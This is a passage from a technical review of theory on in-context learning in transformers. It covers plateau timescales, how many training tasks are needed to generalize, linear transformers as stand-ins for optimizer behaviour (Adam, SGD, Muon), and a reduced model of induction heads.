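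The wait depends on how many trained factors start small, which may differ from the number of matrices in the model. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves this for fully connected networks with smooth nonlinear activations. If r layers start at a small scale ε and the others start at ordinary size, the wait doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. Adding layers of ordinary size changes the wait only by a constant factor. The last column of the table shows the same pattern. Rawal and DeWeese did not study attention, but their result makes it unlikely that the pattern depends on the algebra of linear models.

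### Exact timescales with vector labels

A merged key-query matrix doesn't always give a single drop. Mainali and Teixeira (2025) also use one in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, but their labels are lists of D numbers instead of single numbers, so the hidden rule and the part of the value matrix that acts on the labels are both matrices. Each direction has its own pair of trained numbers instead of sharing one v with the others. The model behaves like D copies of the two-factor example running side by side.

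Let s be the input variance in one direction and a the product of its two trained numbers. Mainali and Teixeira derive

a(t) = a∞ a₀ / [a₀ + (a∞ − a₀) e^(−2t/τ)],  where τ = 1/(ηPs²)

In this formula, a₀ is the starting value, a∞ the final value, η the learning rate and P the number of training tasks. The wait is about (τ/2) ln(a∞/a₀). A direction with a quarter of the variance therefore takes roughly 16 times as long to learn. When the variances are far enough apart, the loss shows several plateaus and drops. Simulations followed the predicted curve closely.

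The exact solution depends on all the task matrices having the same eigenvectors as the input covariance, and the derivation assumes that the trained matrices have them too. Without this assumption, the eigenvector directions would influence each other, so their equations could not be solved separately.

Mainali and Teixeira then looked for similar stages in attention-only transformers with softmax and one to four layers. They tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices, which measures how many directions carry a substantial share of a matrix's total size. If a model learns its directions one after another, the effective rank should first fall and later recover. In models with at least two layers, the effective rank of the key-query matrices dipped around when in-context learning appeared. The one-layer model, which failed at the in-context task, showed no dip.

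In the attention-only models, the directions in the weight matrices settled fairly early, before in-context learning appeared or at about the same time. In a model trained on modular arithmetic, they settled late, together with a delayed improvement on unseen problems.

These observations fit the idea of learning in stages, but they test the solvable model only loosely. The model predicts that learning times vary as 1/s², but Mainali and Teixeira did not compare the timing in the softmax models with input variances. The settled directions are even weaker evidence, because the exact solution assumes that the directions are aligned throughout and so can't predict when they settle.

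### Which statements survive

The order of learning changes least across the versions. All of them learn directions with more input variance sooner, including the model with one trained matrix if its inputs have unequal variances. For long prompts, that model's equation gives a learning time proportional to 1/s³, with no plateaus between directions. For this task, it is therefore fairly safe to claim that a model learns the dominant directions first, but not that it learns them in separate jumps.

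The jumps also require small starting weights. Zhang, Singh and colleagues found that larger starting weights shortened every plateau in linear attention, whether the matrices were merged or separate. At the largest scale they tried, the loss fell exponentially, much as it does with one trained matrix. Starting values used in practice often lie between these extremes and give curves that mix both shapes. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that the growth of a product of trained matrices also depended on their starting scale in a task using Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one.

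The number of heads also affects the training curve. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes how small differences between heads with separate matrices widen early in training. The head with the largest starting weights finishes growing while the others are still near zero, so plateaus can remain even if all directions have equal variance. With more heads, the largest starting weights are closer together and the plateaus are shorter. Merged attention with single-number labels doesn't need heads to grow one after another, because one head can represent the whole solution.

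Even with three small trained factors, whether a plateau appears also depends on the optimizer. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed linear attention with separate matrices under a simplified version of Muon, a recent optimizer that gives all directions in a matrix update the same size. All heads then learn at once, without the sequence of plateaus. For long prompts, the time to learn a direction with variance s is proportional to 1/s^(1/3), so a direction with a quarter of the variance takes only about 1.6 times as long.

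In the scalar example, the corresponding rule moves each factor at a constant speed, however small the gradient is. At speed 1, the product reaches one half after 0.5 time units with one factor, 0.7 with two and 0.8 with three. The result of Dragutinović and colleagues assumes that the weights start aligned with the input directions and covers only simplified Muon. It still shows that the plateaus come from ordinary gradient descent acting on the product, not from the product alone.

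The claim that parametrization leaves the solution unchanged is limited to the predictions of linear attention on this regression task. Vashisht and Ramaswamy found that softmax attention trained to predict the next token reached similarly low losses with merged and separate matrices, but with different attention patterns. When both the key-query and the output-value pairs were separate, the model made many correct predictions while placing little attention on the informative tokens.

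Training the key and query weights faster than the rest shifted attention towards those tokens. In a six-layer model that answered questions about a text, a 20-fold higher learning rate for these weights raised the share of cases with strongly focused attention from 13% to 43%, but the test score rose only from 56.1 to 56.9 out of 100. A researcher who inspects attention patterns to learn how a model solves a task could reach different conclusions about two models that perform about equally well.

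A plateau in a full transformer may also have a cause that these models leave out. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) measured how long transformers took to make any progress at predicting cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Increasing the context length shortened this wait up to a point, because longer contexts carried more information, but further increases lengthened it, in some cases beyond the 10,000 steps of training. The approximate formula for the initial wait in merged linear attention, (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w₀), doesn't contain the context length. Counting small factors is therefore not enough to explain every sudden gain. When induction heads form, for example, attention also has to find the right earlier token.

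## How many training tasks are needed before the model generalizes

With only ten training prompts, Bai and Huang's model memorized the answers. Proofs that use the population loss cannot show this failure because they don't account for the limited number of tasks in a real training set. A model that fits all of those tasks may still be unable to solve a new one. Researchers now predict that a linear attention layer begins to solve new regression tasks once the number of different weight vectors w in training exceeds the number of input dimensions. Full transformers match parts of this prediction but differ widely from others.

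### A threshold in full transformers

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) raised this question with an experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained an eight-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on noisy regression problems with D = 8 and up to 16 examples. Before training, they drew a fixed set of T hidden w's from a standard Gaussian. Every training prompt used a w from this set, with fresh inputs and noise. They then tested the model on new w's from the same Gaussian.

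They compared the model's predictions with those of two ideal methods. One is a pure memorizer, which averages all T training w's, weighted by how well each fits the examples. No method does better on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It uses no information about the training set and is the best possible method for new tasks.

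With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizer and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved from the memorizer towards ridge regression, even though memorizing would give a lower training loss. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues kept T fixed and trained on more prompts. The extra prompts brought the model closer to the memorizer below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. For a smaller transformer with four layers, the threshold was about 2,900 tasks. Weight decay lowered the threshold, while more layers, wider layers or more input dimensions raised it.

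### Training as one large regression

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, set out to explain these findings with a single linear attention layer. They set one block of the value matrix to zero and multiply the remaining value weight into the merged key-query matrix. The prediction is then almost the formula from the one-layer case:

ŷ = Σⱼₖ Gⱼₖ x′ⱼ bₖ + a small term containing the average squared label

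As in Bai and Huang's model, each trained weight multiplies a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Training the layer is therefore a linear regression with D(D+1) coefficients and one data point per training prompt. Lu and colleagues calculate the final weights with the standard formula for ridge regression, rather than following them through training.

That formula contains a large random matrix built from the training prompts. Random matrix theory can replace it with exact averages when D is very large, provided that the other quantities grow at suitable rates:

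- The context length N grows in proportion to D, because estimating D coefficients takes on the order of D examples.
- The number of different tasks T also grows in proportion to D, because roughly that many w's are needed to cover all directions.
- The number of training prompts P grows in proportion to D², because the layer has about D² weights.

The error then depends only on N/D, T/D, P/D², the label noise and the penalty strength. Lu and colleagues describe some steps of their derivation as heuristic, but simulations at D = 100 closely match the formulas.

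### One task per dimension

To detect memorizing, Lu and colleagues subtract the error on training tasks, measured with fresh prompts, from the error on new tasks. Ridge regression has a gap of zero, because it treats both alike. For the linear layer with very long prompts, many training prompts and no label noise, the gap is

1 − T/D if T is below D, and 0 otherwise

on a scale where always guessing zero has an error of 1. Label noise widens the gap below T = D but leaves the threshold where it is.

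A geometric argument gives the same answer. In a long prompt, the vector b points along w. The T hidden w's used in training span at most T of the D dimensions, so b almost never leaves that subspace during training, and G learns nothing useful outside it. A new random w has on average a fraction 1 − T/D of its squared length outside the subspace, and the layer misses that part. The layer memorizes only in the sense that it learns the subspace containing the training tasks. It cannot recall individual tasks as the ideal memorizer does, because that would require computing exponentials of the prompt.

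The threshold is less sharp with shorter prompts. The errors below come from the formulas of Lu and colleagues, evaluated with no penalty, P = 4D², and a noise variance of 0.01. Each cell gives the error on new tasks, with the error on training tasks in parentheses.

| Different training tasks | N = D | N = 10D | N = 100D | N = 1,000D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D/2 | 0.95 (0.41) | 0.67 (0.07) | 0.77 (0.02) | 2.25 (0.01) |
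| D | 0.83 (0.53) | 0.31 (0.11) | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.14 (0.01) |
| 2D | 0.76 (0.60) | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.03 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| 10D | 0.70 (0.67) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.03 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.01) |

At N = D, the error is large even with ten training tasks per dimension, because the prompt contains too little information. But the gap in error between new and training tasks still shrinks quickly, in proportion to D/T when T is large. The ideal memorizer, by contrast, would need a number of training tasks exponential in D to do well on new ones.

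### When longer prompts hurt

In the first row of the table, the error on training tasks keeps falling as the prompts get longer, but the error on new tasks drops to 0.67 and then climbs to 2.25, more than twice the error of guessing zero.

The cause is again the directions that the training tasks don't cover. In those directions b contains only sampling noise, which shrinks as N grows. Training without a penalty still uses these tiny values to fit the label noise in the training prompts, which requires larger weights as the values get smaller. On a new task, b has a real component in the same directions, and the large weights amplify it. Lu and colleagues show that the error grows without limit if there are at most D tasks and more than D² prompts. They attribute this divergence to the missing penalty, so some weight decay should prevent it.

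This result is consistent with the earlier finding about longer test prompts. That finding was for a layer with fixed weights, while here the training prompts also get longer, which changes the weights.

### Counting prompts and counting tasks

The number of prompts, P, has its own threshold, at D². When prompts are very long, each has a new task, and the noise variance is 0.01, the error is 0.52 at P = D²/2 and 0.20 at 0.9D². It becomes infinite at D², then falls to 0.11 at 1.1D² and 0.02 at 2D². Statisticians call this pattern double descent. At the peak, the layer has about as many weights as data points, so it can barely fit every noisy label, and some weights become enormous. Bai and Huang's extremely small eigenvalue at D² prompts has the same cause. Penalizing large weights flattens the peak.

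The distinction between prompts and tasks also explains why an earlier result seems to require about D² tasks instead of D. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) give every training prompt its own w, so their number of tasks, T, is also their number of prompts. They proved that in the worst case the linear layer's excess error falls roughly as D²/T, which suggests that it needs about D² prompts. Lu and colleagues also find that D² prompts are needed, but in their setting those prompts can share a few times D tasks.

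The worst case is when the inputs vary equally in all directions, which Lu and colleagues assume. If the variance falls off quickly from one direction to the next, few directions matter and the bound of Wu and colleagues becomes much smaller. In their simulations with such inputs, the error after 100,000 tasks hardly changed as D rose from 10 to 100.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the trained layer's error is of the same order as that of the best ridge regression when training and test prompts have similar lengths. Their theorem assumes label noise at least comparable to the signal, so it does not cover the earlier example, which had no noise and showed a large gap to least squares. They also trained a three-layer transformer at D = 20, and its error likewise approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks grew, which confirms the trend but not the rate.

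### What softmax models confirm

Lu and colleagues tested the scaling rules on four less simplified models: linear attention with separate key, query and value matrices, softmax attention alone, and stacks of two or three blocks with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. They kept the packed columns and a single head, and trained for many passes over a fixed set of prompts. Errors peaked at an intermediate number of prompts in the softmax models too. According to the theory, the number of prompts at the peak should grow as D². The last column of the table below shows the growth from D = 20 to D = 80 implied by each fitted exponent.

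| Model | Fitted exponent | Growth from D = 20 to D = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2 | 16-fold |
| Linear attention, all matrices trained | 1.87 | 13-fold |
| Softmax attention only | 1.66 | 10-fold |
| Two full blocks | 2.13 | 19-fold |
| Three full blocks | 2.08 | 18-fold |

The theory's forecast is least accurate for softmax attention alone. Adding the feed-forward layers and more depth brings the exponent back near 2, so restoring more parts of the transformer doesn't necessarily move a model further from the theory. Lu and colleagues expect the peak to disappear when training uses fresh data at every step. Large language models are trained in nearly this way, so the peak may matter less for them.

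The two-block model was trained at D = 20, 40 and 80, with P = 10D² and N = D. The curves for the three dimensions roughly coincided when plotted against T/D, which supports the claim that the required number of tasks grows in proportion to D. The performance gap between new and training tasks approached zero somewhat below T = D, so this transformer needed fewer tasks than the linear layer.

The transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues needed far more tasks than the linear theory predicts. At D = 8, the theory predicts the change at 8 tasks, but their larger model still behaved like the memorizer at 64, and its threshold was above 16,000, over 2,000 times the prediction. Part of the discrepancy comes from definitions, because the theory's threshold marks where the gap closes, while theirs marks where further training starts to favour the general method over memorization.

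The amount of training probably also matters. The two-block model saw 4,000 different prompts at D = 20 and 64,000 at D = 80, while the standard runs of Raventós and colleagues used 128 million, or nearly 8,000 per task even with 16,384 tasks. With that many prompts, a large transformer can learn each w individually, which the linear layer cannot do. This would also explain why larger transformers had higher thresholds. The linear theory therefore explains why a transition occurs and how it scales with dimension in lightly trained models, but not where it occurs in a transformer that can memorize individual tasks.

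### A ladder of checks in classification

*In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, October 2026) shows more clearly where such a forecast fails. It replaces the numerical labels with zeros and ones. The probability of a one rises with w·x, and the model must predict that probability for the new input. The model outputs a logit, a number that a fixed S-shaped function converts into a probability. The theory forecasts the whole distribution of logits across prompts, which is more demanding than forecasting an average error. Every prompt has its own w, so the checks cover context length and the number of prompts, not task diversity.

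The forecast closely matched simulations of the reduced model, with one trained matrix as in Lu and colleagues, at D = 32 and D = 64. It also held when Rysmakhanov and colleagues trained the full key, query and value matrices of linear attention at D = 16. Small deviations appeared only in the tails of the distribution, when the prompts were short and few. Merging and dropping matrices therefore made little difference here.

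The linear theory's forecast failed when Rysmakhanov and colleagues used softmax attention at D = 32. The model's logits varied noticeably less than both the predicted logits and the true ones. Longer prompts brought them closer to the true values, but additional training prompts mainly reduced their spread further. The paper plots the distributions but doesn't give a single number for the mismatch. The softmax model had a lower test loss than the linear theory predicted with 5D² training prompts and a higher one with 20D², so a constant correction factor could not fix the forecast.

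Softmax may not explain the entire difference. In these runs, the labels also followed w·x more closely than in the linear checks, and training started from identity matrices and used weight decay and early stopping. An experiment that changed only the softmax would better isolate its effect.

### Which tasks the training set contains

In all these results, the w's had no preferred direction, so only their number mattered. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, let the training and test tasks favour different directions, described by covariance matrices C_train and C_test. The linear layer's error then splits into a general part and a part that measures how badly the two sets of tasks match. A rough version of the second part is

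tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) / D

which is large when the test tasks lie in directions that were rare in training. The exact measure replaces C_train⁻¹ with a matrix that also reflects how much of C_train a limited number of noisy prompts and tasks can reveal.

More training tasks lower the error when the training and test tasks match well, but can raise it when they match badly, because the layer specializes further in directions that the test tasks hardly use. According to the theory, when there are few training tasks, they should concentrate somewhat more on the dominant directions than the test tasks do, so training on the test distribution isn't always best. The benefit of this extra concentration fades as T grows.

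Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with softmax and feed-forward layers at D = 20 and tested it on many task distributions. The rank correlation between their measure and the transformer's error was 0.99, which is a strong result for a formula derived without softmax, although the rough version above already reached 0.96. Centered kernel alignment, a general-purpose similarity measure, reached only 0.39. A rank correlation shows only that the measure sorts test distributions correctly from easy to hard, not that the formula predicts the size of the transformer's error, and the classification results are a reason for caution about that.

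Training and test tasks differ more sharply when the training tasks leave out some directions entirely. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw w from several low-dimensional subspaces that partly overlap. They prove that linear attention then solves tasks anywhere in the combined span of these subspaces, including those that mix directions never seen together in training. Outside the span, its error grows with the angle between the new task and the span. The span also explains the threshold at T = D, where the training tasks first cover the whole space.

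Kwon and colleagues use "task diversity" to mean the number of directions that the subspaces do not share, which is different from T. This kind of diversity also speeds up training. When two subspaces overlap, the shared directions occur in every prompt, so the layer learns them first. It then learns the other directions quickly, and the initial plateau is shorter than when w comes from one Gaussian over the same span. The plateau was also shorter in a GPT-2 model at D = 15. Training time can therefore differ between two training sets with the same number of tasks and the same span.

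### Correlated examples and repeated steps

The forecasts so far also assume that the examples in a prompt are independent, which successive words in a text are not. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, let each input resemble its neighbours. If the new input x′ remains independent of the examples, the linear layer behaves as if the prompt were shorter:

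N_eff = N (1 + ρ) / (k + ρ)

Here ρ is the noise variance and k measures the correlations, with k = 1 for independent inputs. If the correlation falls by a factor of e every five positions and the noise is low, k is about 5, and a prompt of 100 examples is equivalent to about 20 independent ones. The formula worked well across the attention models tested, including softmax. It requires correlations that are short compared with the prompt. If they extend over a distance that grows with N, the effective length no longer grows in proportion to D, and the limit used by Lu and colleagues no longer applies.

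The error falls when x′ is correlated with the examples before it, because nearby examples give more information about the answer. Linear attention improves modestly and softmax attention improves much more, probably because softmax can concentrate on the most relevant examples, while the linear layer must work with averages over the prompt. The linear theory therefore correctly predicts how much less repetitive examples help, but it misses most of the benefit that softmax gets from examples related to x′.

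The number of training tasks needed also depends on how many times the model applies what it learned. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026), a linear attention layer estimates w, adds the estimate to the prompt and refines it over many steps. This is a simplified form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps. Each step multiplies the remaining error by a matrix that depends on the trained weights. If there were too few training tasks, this matrix enlarges some errors, and the estimate improves at first but then gets worse.

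For noiseless labels, the formula gives a critical number of tasks of 3.5D when N = 2D and about 1.6D when N = 4D. So a training set that is large enough for one step may be too small for twenty. If the prompt has fewer than D examples, further steps cannot remove the error even with plenty of training tasks, because the examples do not determine w.

Takanami and Pehlevan found the same three outcomes (steady improvement, eventual deterioration and an early standstill) in fully trained linear attention and in softmax attention at D = 50. Where the error kept falling, it fell nearly exponentially with linear attention, as predicted, but more slowly with softmax. They suggest that softmax limits the size of each update, so a softmax model may need more steps than the theory predicts to reach the same accuracy.

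## A three-layer linear transformer as a stand-in for optimizer behaviour

In *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (to Understand Transformer Optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer linear transformer on in-context linear regression and checked whether it was hard to train in the same ways as full transformers. They justified the model by its resemblance to full transformers, whereas theorists usually justify a simplified model by what they can prove about it. If the resemblance is close enough, researchers could study optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights during training, on a model with 216 weights.

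### What the extra layers compute

A single linear attention layer takes one gradient step with a learned matrix G. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved that L layers take L such steps if the weights obey two constraints: the key-query matrix compares only inputs, and the value matrix reads and writes only labels. The inputs then stay the same from layer to layer and only the labels change, as in the hand-built layers of von Oswald and colleagues. Layer ℓ has its own matrix G_ℓ and updates the estimate of w as follows:

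ŵ → ŵ + G_ℓ (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŵ·xᵢ) xᵢ

Without label noise, the error after L layers is

w − ŵ = (I − G_L S) ⋯ (I − G₂ S)(I − G₁ S) w

where S is again the matrix of average products between the input coordinates. Suppose that a prompt has two coordinates and S is diagonal, with entries 0.5 and 1.5. One step of size 1 leaves half of the error in each coordinate. Two steps of sizes 2 and 2/3 remove it completely, because each step corrects one coordinate exactly. But the trained matrices are the same for every prompt, so they can't fit every S this well.

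Less is known about which matrices training finds than in the single-layer case. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues gave the inputs covariance Λ and the w's covariance Λ⁻¹, and proved that the gradient becomes arbitrarily small among weights for which every G_ℓ is a multiple of Λ⁻¹. Training could therefore plausibly end at such weights, but they have not been proven optimal. In an experiment with three layers, D = 5 and N = 20, training approached them, and the loss fell almost to zero.

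When Ahn, Cheng and colleagues also let the value matrix change the inputs, each layer learned both to take a gradient step and to transform the inputs. This transformation allowed later steps to make more even progress in all directions.

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, found a related effect with softmax. They trained an attention-only transformer on problems with 15 coefficients and 15 examples, rotating the coordinates randomly at every layer during training to make the learned calculation easier to identify. The layers mixed the examples with one another, changing inputs and labels in the same way, so that the problem kept its solution but became easier to solve. The condition number of the examples' matrix of inner products (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. The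 error did not shrink from layer to layer as it does in gradient descent. The constrained linear model therefore performs exactly one gradient step per layer, but this softmax model does not.

### A rotation when layers share their weights

Ott studied the constrained model when all layers must use the same matrix G (weight tying). With two layers, D = 2 and standard Gaussian inputs, the best G is a multiple of the identity for prompts of up to 14 examples. With 15 or more, it also includes a rotation, so each step moves at an angle to the usual gradient direction. Clockwise and anticlockwise rotations work equally well.

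The example with entries 0.5 and 1.5 suggests that the rotation lets two identical steps achieve what would otherwise take two different ones, although the following calculation is not Ott's. Two equal steps of size 1 leave a quarter of the error in each coordinate. If G instead has the rows (1, 0.577) and (−0.577, 1), it moves error between the coordinates, and two identical steps leave no error. In short prompts, S probably varies too much for one fixed rotation to help on average.

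The threshold depends on the model's size. Ott found that at D = 6 the rotation appeared at 39 examples with two layers and at 15 with four. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) proved that the best shared matrix is close to Λ⁻¹, which contains no rotation. The two results are compatible because that theorem applies only to very long prompts. As Ott restates its conditions, it requires more than a million examples even for two layers and D = 2.

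The rotation may not exist outside this model. In Ott's preliminary checks, it disappeared from linear transformers without the weight constraints. Ott also compared the language model BERT with ALBERT, a variant that shares weights across layers, and found no significant difference in the corresponding part of their attention matrices.

### Five features of transformer training

Ahn, Yun and colleagues did not impose these constraints. They trained every entry of the value matrix and the merged key-query matrix in all three layers, so their model was free to learn something other than gradient steps. They set D to 5 and used three data settings:

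- 20 examples with standard Gaussian inputs
- 5 examples with standard Gaussian inputs
- 20 examples with heavy-tailed inputs, which point in random directions and differ enormously in length (their squared length averages 1, but half of them have a squared length below 0.006)

They then looked for five features that earlier studies had reported in full transformers, and found all of them to some degree:

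- Adam trains the model better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD estimates the gradient from a random batch of data and uses the same step size for all weights. Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. With the learning rate tuned for both, Adam reached a lower loss in all three settings.
- The gradient noise is heavy-tailed. Every batch gives a slightly different gradient, and very large deviations occur more often than a Gaussian distribution would predict.
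- The loss is worse conditioned under SGD. Its curvature differs more between directions, so a step small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in most others.
- Adam moves in directions with less curvature. It can therefore take longer steps before the loss starts to rise again.
- Curvature grows with the gradient. A safe step size at one point in training may be too large at another. The match was only partial here, and earlier work had also found this feature in other kinds of network.

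Ahn, Yun and colleagues measured conditioning by dividing the largest curvature by the median curvature. The table gives SGD's value divided by Adam's, with standard deviations in parentheses. They took the values for a full transformer from an earlier study by Jiang, Malik and Li.

| Model | Iteration 750 | Iteration 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformer, layer 15 | 1.65 (0.65) | 2.01 (1.00) |
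| Full transformer, layer 17 | 1.91 (0.53) | 1.43 (0.63) |
| Full transformer, layer 22 | 3.54 (1.21) | 2.28 (1.18) |
| Linear transformer, 20 examples | 1.76 (0.40) | 1.58 (0.41) |
| Linear transformer, 5 examples | 3.14 (0.97) | 5.98 (2.86) |
| Linear transformer, heavy-tailed inputs | 9.57 (13.3) | 6.53 (3.55) |

All the ratios are above one, so SGD had the worse conditioning in both kinds of model, but the sizes of the ratios agree much less well. At iteration 750, the first two linear settings fall within the range of the full transformer, while the heavy-tailed setting is far above it. The standard deviation in that setting exceeds the mean, so the six runs must have differed widely. With 5 examples, the ratio nearly doubled by iteration 1,250, while it fell in the other two settings. The measurements also aren't fully comparable, because Jiang and colleagues approximated the curvatures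 by the diagonal entries of the curvature matrix.

The ratios range so widely that one can easily find a data setting whose ratio resembles that of some transformer layer. The table supports the claim that SGD is worse conditioned in both models, but not the claim that the linear model predicts how much worse.

### Whether the causes match too

A linear transformer and a language model can be hard to train in the same way for different reasons. The linear transformer has one possible source of heavy-tailed noise that softmax attention lacks. Each linear layer is cubic in its input, so the output of three layers can be a polynomial of degree 27 in the numbers in the prompt, and the gradient of the squared error can reach degree 54. Such polynomials occasionally take huge values, even with Gaussian inputs. Softmax weights add up to one, which prevents attention from multiplying its inputs in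 this way. In a language model, heavy-tailed noise may instead come from the text, for example because some words are very rare.

Further experiments by Ahn, Yun and colleagues show that the features can vary separately. They compared the heavy-tailed inputs with inputs of constant length. This is a cleaner comparison than the one in the table, where the heavy-tailed inputs also had a smaller average squared length than the Gaussian ones (1 instead of 5). Heavier-tailed inputs made the gradient noise heavier-tailed, widened the gap in conditioning and slowed both optimizers. But Adam's relative advantage hardly changed, so heavy-tailed noise does not seem to be its main cause, even in this model. Earlier experiments on full transformers support this conclusion, because Adam kept its advantage when researchers removed the noise by computing each gradient on the whole dataset.

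Ahn, Yun and colleagues measured curvature along the path each optimizer took, so the conditioning result can also be read in two ways. Better conditioning could explain why Adam trains faster, or Adam could reach better-conditioned regions because it follows a different path.

Depth may also explain Adam's lead over SGD, which grew as the number of layers rose from two to eight. Deeper linear transformers multiply more trained matrices together, which may slow SGD, as in the earlier calculation with one, two and three factors. The experiment did not separate this from the other effects of depth.

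The linear transformer shows that Adam can outperform SGD without softmax, feed-forward layers or natural text. Later work on larger models confirms that softmax is unnecessary. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention layers of a 50-million-weight language model with gated convolutions, which combine nearby tokens without softmax. The final loss with SGD was about 8% higher than with Adam in the original model and about 10% higher in the modified one.

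They also found that no single factor explained the gap across language, images, genetic sequences and graphs. A vision transformer trained on a large image collection could do better with SGD than with Adam. The most consistent pattern was that larger batches favoured Adam. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, similarly found that SGD could roughly match Adam on language when batches were small and its settings were well tuned. Those settings included momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Ahn, Yun and colleagues tuned the learning rate but fixed the momentum at 0.9, so the size of the gap in their model may partly reflect that choice.

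### A prediction about Muon

Linear attention is more informative about optimizers when it yields a prediction that researchers can test on another model. Several studies of Muon, an optimizer that takes equal steps in all directions, use linear attention this way. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) analyses one linear attention layer on prompts that all share the same inputs. It proves that a simplified version of Muon converges at a rate that doesn't depend on how badly conditioned those inputs are.

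This even learning can help when some data are rare. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon learned rare classes better than Adam, and attributes this to Muon's equal treatment of directions. Dragutinović and colleagues, who had shown that simplified Muon learns all heads of linear attention at once, looked for a drawback. They simulated a layer with 20 heads on a task with two input directions. Gradient descent used only as many heads as the task required, while Muon used all of them. They therefore suspected that Muon would store related skills in separate heads and miss the rule that connects them.

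To test this, they trained a two-layer softmax transformer with two heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence counted around a cycle of eight numbers in equal steps. A step of 2, for example, gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and then 1 again. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, leaving out −2. The model trained with SGD could continue sequences with a step of −2 almost as well as those with a step of 2, but the model trained with Muon did poorly on the −2 sequences. The difference remained with three or four heads per layer, and when −1 was the missing step.

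So the prediction held when Dragutinović and colleagues restored softmax, but the difference between SGD and Muon disappeared when they restored other parts. With feed-forward layers or layer normalization, the SGD-trained model also failed on the missing step. It failed again when they replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The Muon-trained model failed even with one head per layer, so its failure may not come from the order in which heads learn.

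Dragutinović and colleagues did not test the prediction on large models. They cite concurrent work in which GPT-2 models trained with Muon memorized more than those trained with Adam or SGD. This result is consistent with their account, but it does not show that related skills ended up in separate heads. A direct comparison at scale would be difficult because plain SGD is too unstable for training large language models.

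## An induction head reduced to three numbers

A linear attention layer solves regression by averaging over the whole prompt, but many in-context tasks depend on one particular earlier token. If the prompt is "cat 7, owl 5, dog 6, owl", the model should answer 5, but the average of the three labels is 6. An induction head can solve this task because softmax lets it concentrate its attention on one position. Muşat and colleagues keep softmax and simplify most of the rest of the transformer, which lets them describe an induction head with three numbers and prove how long it takes to form.

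### The task and the model

The prompt lists N item-label pairs, then repeats one of the items as a query. Items and labels are vectors of D numbers. The model must output the queried item's label, and the loss is the squared error of this prediction alone.

Each item also has a position code of D random numbers. Its label has the same code with the two halves swapped, and the query has no code. The codes are new in every prompt, so they show which label belongs to which item but not where the pair is in the list.

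The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output matrix. It has no feed-forward layers, and each layer uses a single matrix in place of separate key and query matrices. The layers also lack value and output matrices of their own, so each head outputs a weighted average of the complete vectors it attends to.

The least familiar change is to the residual stream. Each layer appends its result to the vector already at a position instead of adding the two, so different kinds of information can't overlap. Researchers call this a disentangled residual stream. It gives each block of a weight matrix a clear meaning. For example, one block in the second layer compares the query with whatever the first layer brought to another position.

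Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) prove in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that this form is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer, provided that the width may grow with depth. Each single-head layer doubles the width, so the vectors in the model of Muşat and colleagues grow from 2D to 4D to 8D numbers, and after twelve layers they would be 4,096 times as long as at the start. The three weight matrices have 4D², 16D² and 8D² entries, which gives the total of 28D² mentioned earlier.

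### From 28D² weights to 19

The reduction to 19 numbers assumes the population loss, in addition to the zero starting weights and rotation-invariant data mentioned earlier. Rotation-invariant here means that rotating all items and labels together, or all position codes, does not change the probability of a prompt.

Starting at zero would stop a linear layer with trained value weights from learning. But softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so an untrained softmax layer returns the average of the positions it can attend to. The output matrix can start learning from that average.

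Now suppose that someone rotates all items and labels by an orthogonal matrix E. The rotated prompts are as likely as the originals, so the average gradient stays the same. If the weights already have the special form that the proof is meant to establish, the attention scores don't change either, and the output rotates together with the right answer. Working backwards through the network, Muşat and colleagues show that the average gradient G of a block that compares content with content must satisfy

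G = EᵀGE for every orthogonal E

Two choices of E show that G is a multiple of the identity. If E flips the sign of one coordinate, the off-diagonal entries in that row and column must equal their own negatives, so they are zero. If E swaps two coordinates, the corresponding diagonal entries must be equal.

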